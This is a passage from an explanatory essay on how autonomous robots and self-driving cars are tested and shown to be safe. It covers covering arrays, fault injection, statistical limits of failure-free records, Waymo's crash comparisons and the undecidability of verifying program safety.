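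A covering array needs a short list of values for each factor, but a robot's sensors can produce millions of different readings. Testers therefore divide the readings into classes and assume that the program treats all readings in a class alike. For the scale under the hospital robot's tray, sensible classes would be empty, light and heavy. A tester would class a one-page prescription as light, but if the scale reads zero, the program treats the tray as empty. Testing the light class with a half-kilogram parcel would never reveal this mismatch.

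Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo themselves warned that the method may be less effective for software that depends on the order of events. NIST later extended covering arrays to sequences. Six events can happen in 720 orders, but ten tests include every ordering of any three, with other events allowed in between. Covering both orderings of any two events takes only two tests, one with all the events in some order and one with that order reversed. These tests do not cover the time between events. A robot may cope with a blocked camera followed by a low battery and still fail if the two occur half a second apart.

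Tests of train-control software suggest that the timing of inputs can matter a lot. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* used covering arrays to test 37 programs from Bombardier Transportation that had small faults planted in their code. Tests covering all pairs of input values caught 52% of the faults on average, and tests covering all groups of four caught about 60%, though the researchers had expected more than 90%. They point out that tests of such programs need to supply the right values at the right moments, which an ordinary covering array does not do. The use of planted faults can't fully explain the low detection rate, even if they differ from natural ones, because the faults in the collision-avoidance software were also planted and tests covering all groups of five exposed every one.

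The list of factors also has to be complete. Raising *t* from two to six does not make the tests cover an object missing from the list, such as the hospital's plastic sheet. This is the most serious objection for a machine that works among the public, because a missing factor leaves the situations that involve it untested, while the other difficulties make testing more expensive or less precise.

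Kuhn, Kacker and Lei observe that generating 1,000 tests is of little help if nobody can determine what the program should do in each one. The easiest solution is to watch only for crashes. Programmers can also build checks into the code, such as a check that a withdrawal reduces a bank balance by the right amount. In a trial on smart cards, these checks exposed 80% to 90% of errors. But two careful engineers might disagree about what a delivery robot should do when it meets a stretcher, a wet floor and a closed door.

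Finally, the ceiling of six conditions comes only from failures that somebody managed to diagnose. Of the 342 medical recalls in the sample, 233 did not contain enough information to count the conditions. A failure that needs nine conditions is harder to reproduce than one that needs two, so it is more likely to go undiagnosed. In the browser and server reports, the researchers sometimes counted conditions that may not have been necessary, so there is also some bias toward overcounting. But nobody knows how many conditions the failures in those 233 medical recalls needed.

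The number of conditions also depends on how one describes a failure, as it did for the NATS flight plan. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo count one condition for the Ariane 5 failure, the rocket's higher horizontal speed. None of the conditions behind the NATS failure would have been an obvious factor for a tester to vary, because people identify a condition like "two waypoints share a code, one on either side of the UK" only after the failure.

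The early data include one autonomous machine, NASA's Remote Agent, which planned the operations of the Deep Space 1 probe without human help. Testing all pairs of inputs found over 80% of the bugs in its planning but only about half of those in the engine and the interfaces. If failures need few conditions because programmers write simple branches, there is no obvious reason for the same limit to hold in machines with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules.

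### Measuring what the tests have missed

Where complete coverage is out of reach, NIST measures partial coverage using *t*-way coverage, the share of all combinations of values for *t* input factors that a set of tests has tried. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* gives an example with four on/off factors and four tests: 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. Four factors form six pairs, each with four possible patterns, which makes 24 patterns. The tests include 19 of them, or 79%. The measurement also shows which five are missing, so a tester knows what to add. Kuhn fills the gaps with three more tests, although two (1100 and 1010) would be enough.

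The same measurement works on tests designed in other ways. Kuhn applied it to 7,489 tests of spacecraft software with 82 variables and found that a few variables accounted for most of the poorly covered combinations.

NIST's *Autonomous Systems* recommends testing self-driving cars on all combinations of five to seven factors or, where that is impractical for a complete vehicle, measuring how many of those combinations the existing tests have covered. It objects that developers mostly report hours or miles of testing, which don't show whether the tests included rare conditions. Its example is a fatal Tesla crash that involved a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the height of the truck and its angle to the car.

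This would improve on counting miles. A regulator could ask how many combinations of weather, lighting, road type and pedestrian behaviour a company had tested, and which ones it had missed. But the percentage depends on which factors are listed. A company could raise its score by deleting "truck height", so a regulator would have to agree the list before relying on the score. NIST says on the same page that this testing can provide "high assurance". Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, say only that such methods can add confidence, and the evidence supports this more modest claim.

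### Feeding robots bad data

Testers can also corrupt the messages between the parts of a working robot. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) describes five years of doing this to 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms and unmanned vehicles for land, sea and air. Most of the systems were prototypes.

A robot's software usually consists of separate components that exchange messages, such as a sensor program that reports the speed to a motor-control program. The researchers' tool intercepted these messages while the robot was running. For a short period, it replaced one field, such as the speed, with a troublesome value from a prepared list and passed everything else through unchanged. This kept the robot's feedback loops working, so the tool could test the robot in the middle of a task. A monitor checked for crashes, freezes and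 violations of safety rules such as "the robot must not move while the emergency stop is on".

The researchers analysed more than 150 bugs from the 11 projects whose results they could publish. Several kinds of bad input recur in their examples:

- Values that are not ordinary numbers. Computers use the marker NaN, "not a number", for the result of an impossible calculation such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether NaN is greater than something comes out false. When one robot's speed reading became NaN, its program therefore never found that the robot was above the speed limit, and the robot kept accelerating.
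- Numbers outside the expected range. A very large angle sent one program into an endless loop. A negative speed defeated another vehicle's limit, because the program compared the speed with the limit without first removing the minus sign, so the limit did not work in reverse.
- Fields that contradict each other, such as a stated size for a grid of data that does not match its height and width.
- Faulty settings files, which developers tended to trust.

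Simple checks on single values would have prevented 58 of the bugs, and checks that related values agree would have prevented 40. Only 14 would have escaped both kinds of check. Most of the bugs came from invalid values that any careful programmer could have screened out, so the remedy is simple, but people often don't apply it. In one case the developers dismissed a report about a robot arm because the input seemed implausible. A few weeks later they triggered the bug by accident, and the arm badly damaged an expensive tool.

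Watching only for crashes would have missed many of the bugs. About 69% of all the bugs caused a crash or a freeze, but many of the systems had no written safety rules to check. In one system that did have them, 64% of the bugs broke a safety rule without a crash or freeze.

The results bear directly on NIST's ceiling of six. Changing a single field once was enough to trigger 42% of the bugs. But when Hutchison and colleagues counted conditions as NIST does, many bugs needed far more, often with restrictions on as many as 10 to 14 fields. Both findings hold because normal operation already satisfies most of the restrictions. The robot has to be switched on, in the right mode and moving, and then one bad value triggers the bug.

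This doesn't quite refute the NIST finding. Some of the 14 restrictions may be so loose that almost any test would satisfy them, and bug reports would rarely mention conditions like that. But it does change the advice for testers, because an input built from scratch is unlikely to match a particular pattern of 14 fields, while an altered real run starts with most of the pattern in place. The study did not compare its tool with other methods, so it doesn't show how many of the bugs an ordinary covering array would have caught.

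### Robot testing today

Eight years later, simulation dominates research on robot testing. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 247 papers and compared them with standard software engineering techniques. Of the papers mainly about the test environment, 43 are about simulation and 13 about real-world tests. Among papers on how to choose tests, 41 concern field trials, 21 derive tests from a model of the robot's behaviour, 16 use scenarios and eight feed in random or altered data. Only two derive tests from the structure of the code.

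The survey cites one example of combinatorial testing, for driver-assistance systems, and found no robotics papers on testing values at the edges of their ranges. The lack of papers on edge testing is surprising, because such testing takes little effort and would catch errors like the scale that reads zero. The survey counts only published papers, so companies may use both techniques without writing about them.

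In scenario search, which researchers have developed mainly for cars, a computer looks for dangerous situations in simulation. An engineer defines a scenario with adjustable numbers, for instance a pedestrian who steps out at a certain distance, speed and angle. The computer runs the scenario and scores the danger, perhaps by the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian. It then changes the numbers, keeps the changes that shrink the gap, and repeats until the car hits the pedestrian or time runs out. In a 2018 study that NIST summarises, Abdessalem and colleagues added machine learning to such a search and found 78% more distinct critical scenarios than with a simpler version. Chur and colleagues describe a similar search by Huck and colleagues for human actions that would lead to harm when people share a workspace with robots.

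In a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues on automated driving, also summarised by NIST, covering arrays that tested three-way combinations of factors found every type of fault in the study, while search and random testing did not do so in every experiment. A plausible reason is that search relies on gradual changes in a risk score. If a change in a pedestrian's speed makes a collision slightly more likely, the score changes too, and the search can continue in that direction. An interaction failure can occur without any gradual change, because the machine may work perfectly under five conditions and fail completely when a sixth is added. An array covers a combination whether or not similar ones look dangerous. However, search can adjust a speed or distance very finely, while an array includes only a few values for each. Some researchers therefore use an array to choose the starting points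 and search to explore around them.

The simulator limits both methods. Chur and colleagues note that friction, sensor noise and materials that change shape are hard to simulate. A simulator also contains only the objects somebody has modelled.

### Covering the world instead of the code

Software engineers have long measured how much of a program their tests run, for example as a percentage of its lines. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, point out that a robot can score perfectly on such a measure and still be unprepared. If its software distinguishes only dry, wet and icy weather, testing all three covers every case in the code, but the code has no case for snow. In one of their stories, a courier robot leaves an icy road to avoid a pile-up, predicts that the white ground will behave like grass, and slides towards a crowd of children with a sledge.

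Their alternative is situation coverage, a measure of how wide a range of external situations the tests have included. Testers can measure it on a large scale by checking whether the test map contains trees, parked cars or a humpback bridge. They can also measure it on a small scale by recording whether the robot ever followed another vehicle or met one head-on. The small-scale version is harder to plan but more informative, since a parked car on the map doesn't test the robot if the robot never drives past it. Testers can also require combinations of elements, as in a covering array.

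Testing against a specification can miss the inputs that the program handles wrongly, because the people who write the tests often share the programmers' assumptions. Someone who lists kinds of terrain, weather and road user without looking at the software is more likely to include a condition the programmers overlooked, such as snow.

Every such list still assumes that the robot will behave alike in all the situations it groups together, which Alexander and colleagues call the uniformity hypothesis. That assumption would fail if, for instance, a robot that handled other vans safely mistook the giant cone on an ice-cream van for a missile and swerved through a garden fence. Alexander and colleagues accept that a measure needs a theory to support it, perhaps based on what has caused trouble for similar machines. They also warn that a patchwork of easy tests, each covering one element, can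 satisfy the measure, and they would never rely on the measure alone.

They understate one difficulty when they say that the problems of justifying situation coverage are no more fundamental than those of other measures. A program has a definite number of lines, and an engineer can know that the tests have run all of them. Nobody has a complete list of situations, so 100% coverage means only that the tests have covered every situation on somebody's list. That list is still worth demanding from a manufacturer, because an experienced hospital porter could read it without knowing any programming and might notice that plastic sheeting is missing.

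## How much does a record of safe operation prove?

A robot working in a real hospital meets situations that nobody listed in advance, such as plastic sheeting. A manufacturer can therefore also let the machine run, count its failures and use the record as evidence of safety. This argument needs no theory of why software fails, and every hour without a failure strengthens it. But the rarer a failure is, the longer the record has to be, and for the worst failures it often has to be impractically long.

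### Three divided by the rate

The failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour or per mile of operation. Suppose it is constant, at *r* failures per hour, and that what happens in one hour has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through *t* hours without a failure is then

*e*^(−*rt*)

A machine that fails once in 1,000 hours on average has a 37% chance of a clean record after 1,000 hours and a 5% chance after 3,000. A clean record of 3,000 hours is therefore good evidence that a machine is better than that, because one so unreliable would manage it only one time in twenty. To show with confidence *C* that the rate is below *r*, the record has to be so long that a machine with rate *r* would have only a 1 − *C* chance of keeping it clean. Setting *e*^(−*rt*) equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *t* gives

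*t* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

For 95% confidence this is about 3/*r*, and for 99% about 4.6/*r*.

Here, 95% confidence means that a machine that wasn't good enough would have had at least a 95% chance of failing during the test. It doesn't mean the machine is 95% likely to be good enough, because that probability also depends on how likely this seemed before the test.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the formula to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Reported injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same for injuries would take only 3.9 million miles without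 one.

If there is a single death, the distance required rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Showing that a car's death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers takes about 11 billion miles, if the test is to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The fleet of 100 would need 500 years to drive that far. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* reasonably asked why the fleet should be so small, since 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But those cars would already be on sale by then, and the test was meant to show whether they were safer before they were sold.

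The target is much harder in civil aviation, where flight-control software may cause at most one catastrophic failure per 10^9 hours. The formula therefore requires three billion failure-free hours, which a thousand aircraft flying nonstop would take 342 years to accumulate.

### Why fixing bugs does not shorten the wait

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates such software requires. Software does not wear out, but its failures can be treated as random because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably. Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10^−9. At that limit, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies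 running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

Speeding up the tests helps only with systems that rarely receive inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second and the system receives one input a month in real use, the expected test time falls to 16 days. At one input an hour, it is 32 years. A flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at this speed would save no time.

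Reliability-growth models don't make testing short enough to be practical, even if the failure rate falls exactly as they predict. Engineers test a program, fix the bug behind each failure, record how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend to estimate the rate after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth, and on the fitted trend each fix divided the rate by about four. At that pace, the program would reach the target of 2.8 × 10^−15 failures per input after 23 fixes. But engineers can't fix the 23rd bug until it has caused a failure, which would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Butler and Finelli argued that running several separately written programs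 together wouldn't solve the problem either, because nobody can show that the programs fail independently.

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, found the same law of diminishing returns at much lower levels of reliability. In tests of a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In a set of IBM products, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure once in 5,000 years of use, but a program with thousands of such faults would still fail often.

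Littlewood's more serious objection, which also applies to modest targets, is that the latest fix may have introduced a new fault, and the record from before the fix can't show how bad that fault is. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free time since the repair. Anyone who updates software every few weeks could then count only a few weeks of operation as evidence.

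### Even odds

In 1993 Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, another specialist in software reliability, asked what a clean record should lead us to expect. Suppose we start from near ignorance and treat every failure rate as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, weights each rate *r* by *e*^(−*rt*), its chance of producing that record. Averaging over all the rates, the chance of a further *s* hours without a failure is

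*t* / (*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, this is one half. If all we know about a hospital robot is that it has worked for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has only an even chance of another 1,000, and a one-in-ten chance of another 9,000. To be 95% sure of the next 1,000 hours, we would need to have seen 19,000 without a failure.

Engineers know more about a robot than its operating record. They know how they designed it, how they tested it, and how similar machines have fared. Knowledge of this kind is why people sensibly board new types of aircraft. But then most of the confidence comes from that knowledge rather than from the record, and somebody has to show that the knowledge is sound.

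### Putting the other knowledge into the sum

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) offers a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor first states only what the engineering evidence supports, for instance "I am 90% sure that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". Many sets of beliefs are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the car. In this example, the worst case assigns the other 10% probability to the car being barely worse than a human driver, because that would take the most driving to detect.

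The calculation is easiest in odds. Being 90% sure means odds of 9 to 1, and being 95% sure means 19 to 1, so an assessor who starts at 90% needs enough miles without a death to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. If *r* is the human death rate per mile, *n* miles without a death multiply the odds by *e*^(0.99*rn*). (The 0.99 allows for the deaths that even the very safe car would occasionally cause.) This assessor needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts only 10% sure has to go from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 19 to 1, which takes 476 million miles.

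The method reduces the number of test miles required by relying on an explicit prior belief, which is also its weakness. Someone has to justify being 90% sure, before any road test, that a car is 100 times safer than a person. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple backup system that stops the car might support such a belief, since engineers can verify simple programs more thoroughly than learned ones. The method can also require far more miles than the classical calculation once people have died. To show a death rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles, while the classical calculation requires 5 billion.

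Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, points out that engineers who decline to estimate a program's failure rate often enter an absurdly small number, such as 10^−31, in their safety calculations. Suppose a program and a mechanical part back each other up, the mechanical part fails one time in 100, and a third part, with no backup, fails one time in 100,000. With 10^−31 entered for the program, the third part looks like the only problem. But if the program really fails one time in 100, the pair fails one time in 10,000, ten times as often as the third part, and engineers who improve only the third part leave the larger risk in place.

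Ashmore, who works at a British defence laboratory, calculates that 4.61 million successful tests are enough to show, with 99% confidence, that the probability of failure is no more than one in a million per use. The laboratory's test program ran 320 cases a second on one processor core, so the tests would take about four hours. Software reliability can therefore be measured in principle. But the method does little for a robot, as Ashmore more or less concedes, because software that runs continuously would need 4.61 million hours of testing, or over 500 years. The test inputs must also occur in the same proportions as in real use, and nobody knows how often unforeseen inputs will occur.

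### What 271 million miles show

Robotaxi companies mostly compare their cars with human drivers rather than with an absolute safety target. This takes far fewer miles because people crash often. Waymo publishes the largest such comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

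| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human figures come from police reports in the same areas, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Location matters a lot because the human injury rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report.

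A company's study of its own product deserves some suspicion, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar result using a different method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses the crash reports that companies must send to the federal government. Because these include trivial contacts that no ordinary driver would report, the researchers read each description and counted only the crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. They found 64 such crashes in 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

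The institute's smaller numbers require caution. Seven of the 64 crashes had injuries of unknown severity or no confirmed injuries, and counting all seven as injury crashes would reduce the 81% advantage to about 72%. Nearly half of the cars were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The advantage was only 35% in San Francisco, where Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may distort the comparison. In Austin, Waymo did 3% worse, based on only two crashes.

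Critics object more to the human benchmark than to the counting. Streetsblog USA considers the benchmark "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car safe, since the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), other critics say that comparing new cars full of sensors with a fleet that includes old ones mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

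Waymo's result holds up despite these fair points about what "safer than humans" means. If we drop its correction for unreported injuries and halve the human rate to allow for bad drivers, Waymo's injury rate is still about half the human one. Waymo also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers of recent models. Emergency braking alone can't plausibly explain that difference, although Waymo took part in this study too. The evidence supports the claim about injury crashes well for Waymo on city streets in these places. The claim doesn't extend to robotaxis in general, since Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that Tesla's had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin.

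### Deaths and freeways

Waymo's total mileage now almost equals Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes no deaths. Federal reports from June 2025 to May 2026 include one death, according to the newspaper article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and died after another car hit him and drove off. Waymo hardly seems to blame, but the figures for human drivers also count deaths regardless of who was to blame.

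Waymo says it has too few miles to judge deaths separately. In the institute's data, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so by a rough calculation they would have had about one in the 50 million miles of that study. Waymo had none, but drivers no better than average would also have had none about a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, the same rate gives about six fatal crashes. If Waymo's full record contained one, average drivers would do at least as well only 2% of the time. If it contained two, the figure would be 6%, and most statisticians would no longer call the difference established. The result depends on a single crash involving a motorcyclist, so the record does not yet settle the question.

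The 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about new kinds of road. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven few miles on them, and its cities get hardly any snow. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that California barred the company's cars from freeways in 2026. Three of them had entered the same closed construction zone on Route 101, and another had reportedly failed to comply with a police vehicle holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, so a table of injury crashes would not include these incidents.

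### Same world, same program

The formula's constant *r* depends on two assumptions, and unforeseen inputs threaten both.

A record of safe operation is evidence of future safety only if future conditions resemble past ones. The record accounts for a machine's response to an unanticipated input only if that input has already come up, and in roughly the same proportion as it will later. Littlewood warns that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody can measure it in one environment and calculate it for another. A thousand quiet nights in a hospital are therefore little evidence of how a machine will perform during an outbreak.

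*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version used to drive them, and that each new version needs some road testing of its own. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, which is common in vehicle safety research and increases statistical power, but it means that much of the record comes from versions no longer in use.

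How quickly driving can test a new software release depends on the kind of harm. Waymo (2026) reported 220 million miles to the end of March, and its fleet adds about 4 million a week. Over 4 million miles, human drivers would have some 15 injury crashes and Waymo's cars, at their usual rate, about three. A release that caused injuries as often as people do would therefore show up in the crash data within a week or two. For deaths, the test takes 275 million miles without a single one, so the release would have to stay unchanged for about 16 months, which is longer than any robotaxi company will go without updating its software.

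Discarding the whole record at each update would be too harsh, since most of the program usually survives and a company with a long run of good releases has probably learned how to make them. Zhao and colleagues calculated the effect of giving the old record partial credit. If one version has driven 69 million clean miles and the assessor is 99% sure that the next is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million clean miles to support the same claim about deaths. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the new version needs 170 million, more than the old version needed. Waymo's school-bus fault arrived in an update, which suggests that 99% confidence would often be too high.

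### One mistake in every car

A fleet can have an excellent average safety record and still fail every time in one rare situation. Suppose that some arrangement of cones and flashing lights occurs once in 500,000 miles, that Waymo's software always gets it wrong, and that one mistake in 20 injures somebody. At 200 million miles a year, the fleet would make this mistake 400 times and cause 20 extra injury crashes. Its injury rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles, and the reported reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 80%. Few readers would notice the change, even though the same mistake would be injuring people every two or three weeks.

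Human drivers have blind spots too, but these vary from driver to driver. If one driver misreads the cones, the next will probably brake. Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars run much the same program, so if one mishandles a situation, the others are likely to do the same, as the three in the construction zone illustrate. An event that affects a whole city at once, such as a flood or a power cut, could also cause a year's worth of these mistakes in an evening. Engadget reports that a malfunction in Wuhan stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road.

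The simple formula cannot account for this, because it treats every mile as an independent trial. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, relax that assumption by treating the chance that one failure directly follows another as a second unknown. This is an improvement, but a regulator can take the simpler step of asking for failures to be counted by situation as well as by mile. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, complains in the Infobae article that aggregate safety dashboards can be used as public relations to play down unusual cases. A list of every situation in which the cars had failed the same way twice would be harder to use for that purpose.

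## Why can a machine not foresee everything its actions will cause?

A list of past failures helps only after the failures have happened. Ideally a machine would predict what an action would cause before taking it, and choose a different action if the result looked bad. Some robots do this in a limited way, but none can do it completely. There are four separate reasons, and the most famous, which comes from mathematical logic, matters least to a robot in a hospital corridor.

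### No method settles every program

Alan Turing, the British mathematician, showed in 1936 that some questions about computing machines cannot be solved by any general method. The best known, the halting problem, is whether a given program will stop or run for ever.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose somebody has written a program called Checker, which takes the text of any program and any input and always reports correctly whether that program will stop. A mischievous programmer can then write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program and does the following:

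1. It uses Checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
2. If Checker reports that it would stop, Contrary goes into an endless loop.
3. If Checker reports that it would run for ever, Contrary stops.

When Contrary is given its own text, it runs for ever if Checker reports that it will stop, and stops if Checker reports that it will run for ever. Checker is wrong either way, so an infallible Checker cannot exist.

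The same difficulty affects questions about harm. A safety checker that could determine, for any robot program, whether the robot will ever unlock its medicine drawer in a public corridor would also solve the halting problem. For any program, we can write a robot program that first runs it in a sealed-off part of memory and, if it stops, sends the robot into the corridor to unlock the drawer. The robot unlocks the drawer only if the original program stops, so checking the robot program would also determine whether the original one stops.

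In 1953 Henry Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no single method can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to safety, since safety depends on what a system does and not on its source code. It concludes that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over the full range of inputs.

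The impossibility applies to a verifier that must handle every possible program, but some individual programs can still be proved safe. A robot program that consists of the instruction "keep the brakes on" will never drive into anybody, whatever its inputs, and the proof takes one line. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) stresses that the impossibility concerns an arbitrary AI system. It proposes starting with a few components proved to have the desired property and combining them only in ways proved to preserve it, which gives an unlimited number of systems guaranteed to have that property.

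A checker can also refuse to certify any program it cannot settle. It will then reject some safe programs, and better rules can reduce these rejections but never eliminate them, as the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) suggests. To see why, suppose a rulebook certified all the safe programs and no others. For any program, one could search the rulebook's certificates while running the program on more and more inputs to look for harm. One of these searches would eventually succeed and settle whether the program was safe, but Rice's theorem rules out a method that does this for every program. A hospital can accept a checker that rejects some safe programs, because it needs only one certified program.

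The theorems also concern idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real robot has limited memory and therefore a finite number of internal states. If it receives no new input and runs for more steps than it has states, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same cycle for ever. In principle, running it for that many steps would therefore show whether its program stops. In practice, engineers put a time limit on each calculation, so it always ends, but possibly without an answer.

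### Too many states to visit

"Long enough" can be a very long time, because even a small memory has a huge number of possible states. A memory of 300 bits, enough for about 37 characters of text, has 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. The number also grows quickly when machines work together. Ten robots sharing a ward, each with only a thousand states, have 10^30 joint states. Engineers call this growth the state explosion.

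Engineers can check whether a robot can cause a collision within fifty steps without visiting every state. They can turn the question into a logical formula with a yes/no variable for each bit of the robot's memory at each step, clauses that describe how one step leads to the next, and a final clause that requires a collision. Any setting of the variables that satisfies all the clauses describes a route to a collision. If no such setting exists, the robot cannot cause a collision within fifty steps, at least in the world that the formula describes.

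The satisfiability problem is to find a setting of the variables that satisfies all the clauses. It is called 3-SAT when each clause involves at most three variables. A proposed solution is easy to check, but trying every setting of *n* variables takes up to 2^*n* attempts. Whether a much faster method exists is part of a larger question, P versus NP. *The Status of the P versus NP Problem* (Fortnow, 2009) describes this as the question of whether a computer can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions it can efficiently verify.

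P versus NP remains open, though AI has produced results on two related questions this autumn. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes a computer-checked proof, by Anthropic's Claude, of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP differ. The proof shows that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity defined for a square table of numbers.

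The other result went against what most researchers had assumed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, held that the time needed for 3-SAT must grow at least as fast as 2^(ε*n*) for some fixed number ε above zero. In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Lance Fortnow covered the news in a post called *The Exponential Time Refutation* on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity* (2026). The new algorithms solve 3-SAT in time

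2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)))

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than *n*, but the hypothesis had ruled out even that. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the results that relied on the hypothesis still hold, with slightly weaker bounds, if a more cautious hypothesis from 1990 is true. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extends the speed-up to every search in which a machine can check a guessed answer.

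Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm is also useless for checking robots so far. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated that for formulas with as many clauses as variables, the algorithm beats the best older methods only above 2^33,858 clauses. Majdoddin's improvements lower that to about 2^420, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the universe. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two people who proposed the hypothesis, expects "no immediate consequences for almost all people", according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). In the same interview, Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, was more hopeful that much more efficient ways of computing would follow.

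Nobody has proved that an exhaustive check must take impossibly long, but every existing method does in the worst cases. Engineers do not always face those cases, and chip designers routinely solve formulas with millions of variables because the formulas have a helpful structure. However, the fifty-step limit made the question easier. Computer scientists believe that determining whether the robot can *ever* cause a collision is a harder kind of problem, which might remain intractable even if P equals NP.

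### Facts that nobody wrote down

Even a search that took no time or computing power would cover only what somebody had put into the formula. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, spent much of his career studying what the formula would have to include. That work revealed three difficulties.

The qualification problem is that no finite list of preconditions seems to guarantee that an action will work. In McCarthy's example of crossing a river in a rowing boat, the boat must not leak, it must have unbroken oars that fit the rowlocks, and anyone can go on adding conditions. Similarly, a hospital robot with power, a clear route and a working lift can still fail to deliver a box because the box is stuck to the tray or the ward moved upstairs that morning.

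The frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969, concerns what an action leaves unchanged. People take it for granted that driving down a corridor does not repaint the walls. A program that reasons by strict logic can't conclude this unless its information implies it. If a robot has 50 possible actions and keeps track of 1,000 facts, its programmers might need to write up to 50,000 statements, nearly all of them about facts that an action does not change.

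The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of an action. When a robot moves a trolley, it also moves everything on the trolley and anything tied to it.

In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett illustrates these difficulties with a story about three robots. The first, R1, needs its spare battery, which is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is also on the wagon. R1 had this fact in its memory but had not inferred that pulling out the wagon would bring the bomb along.

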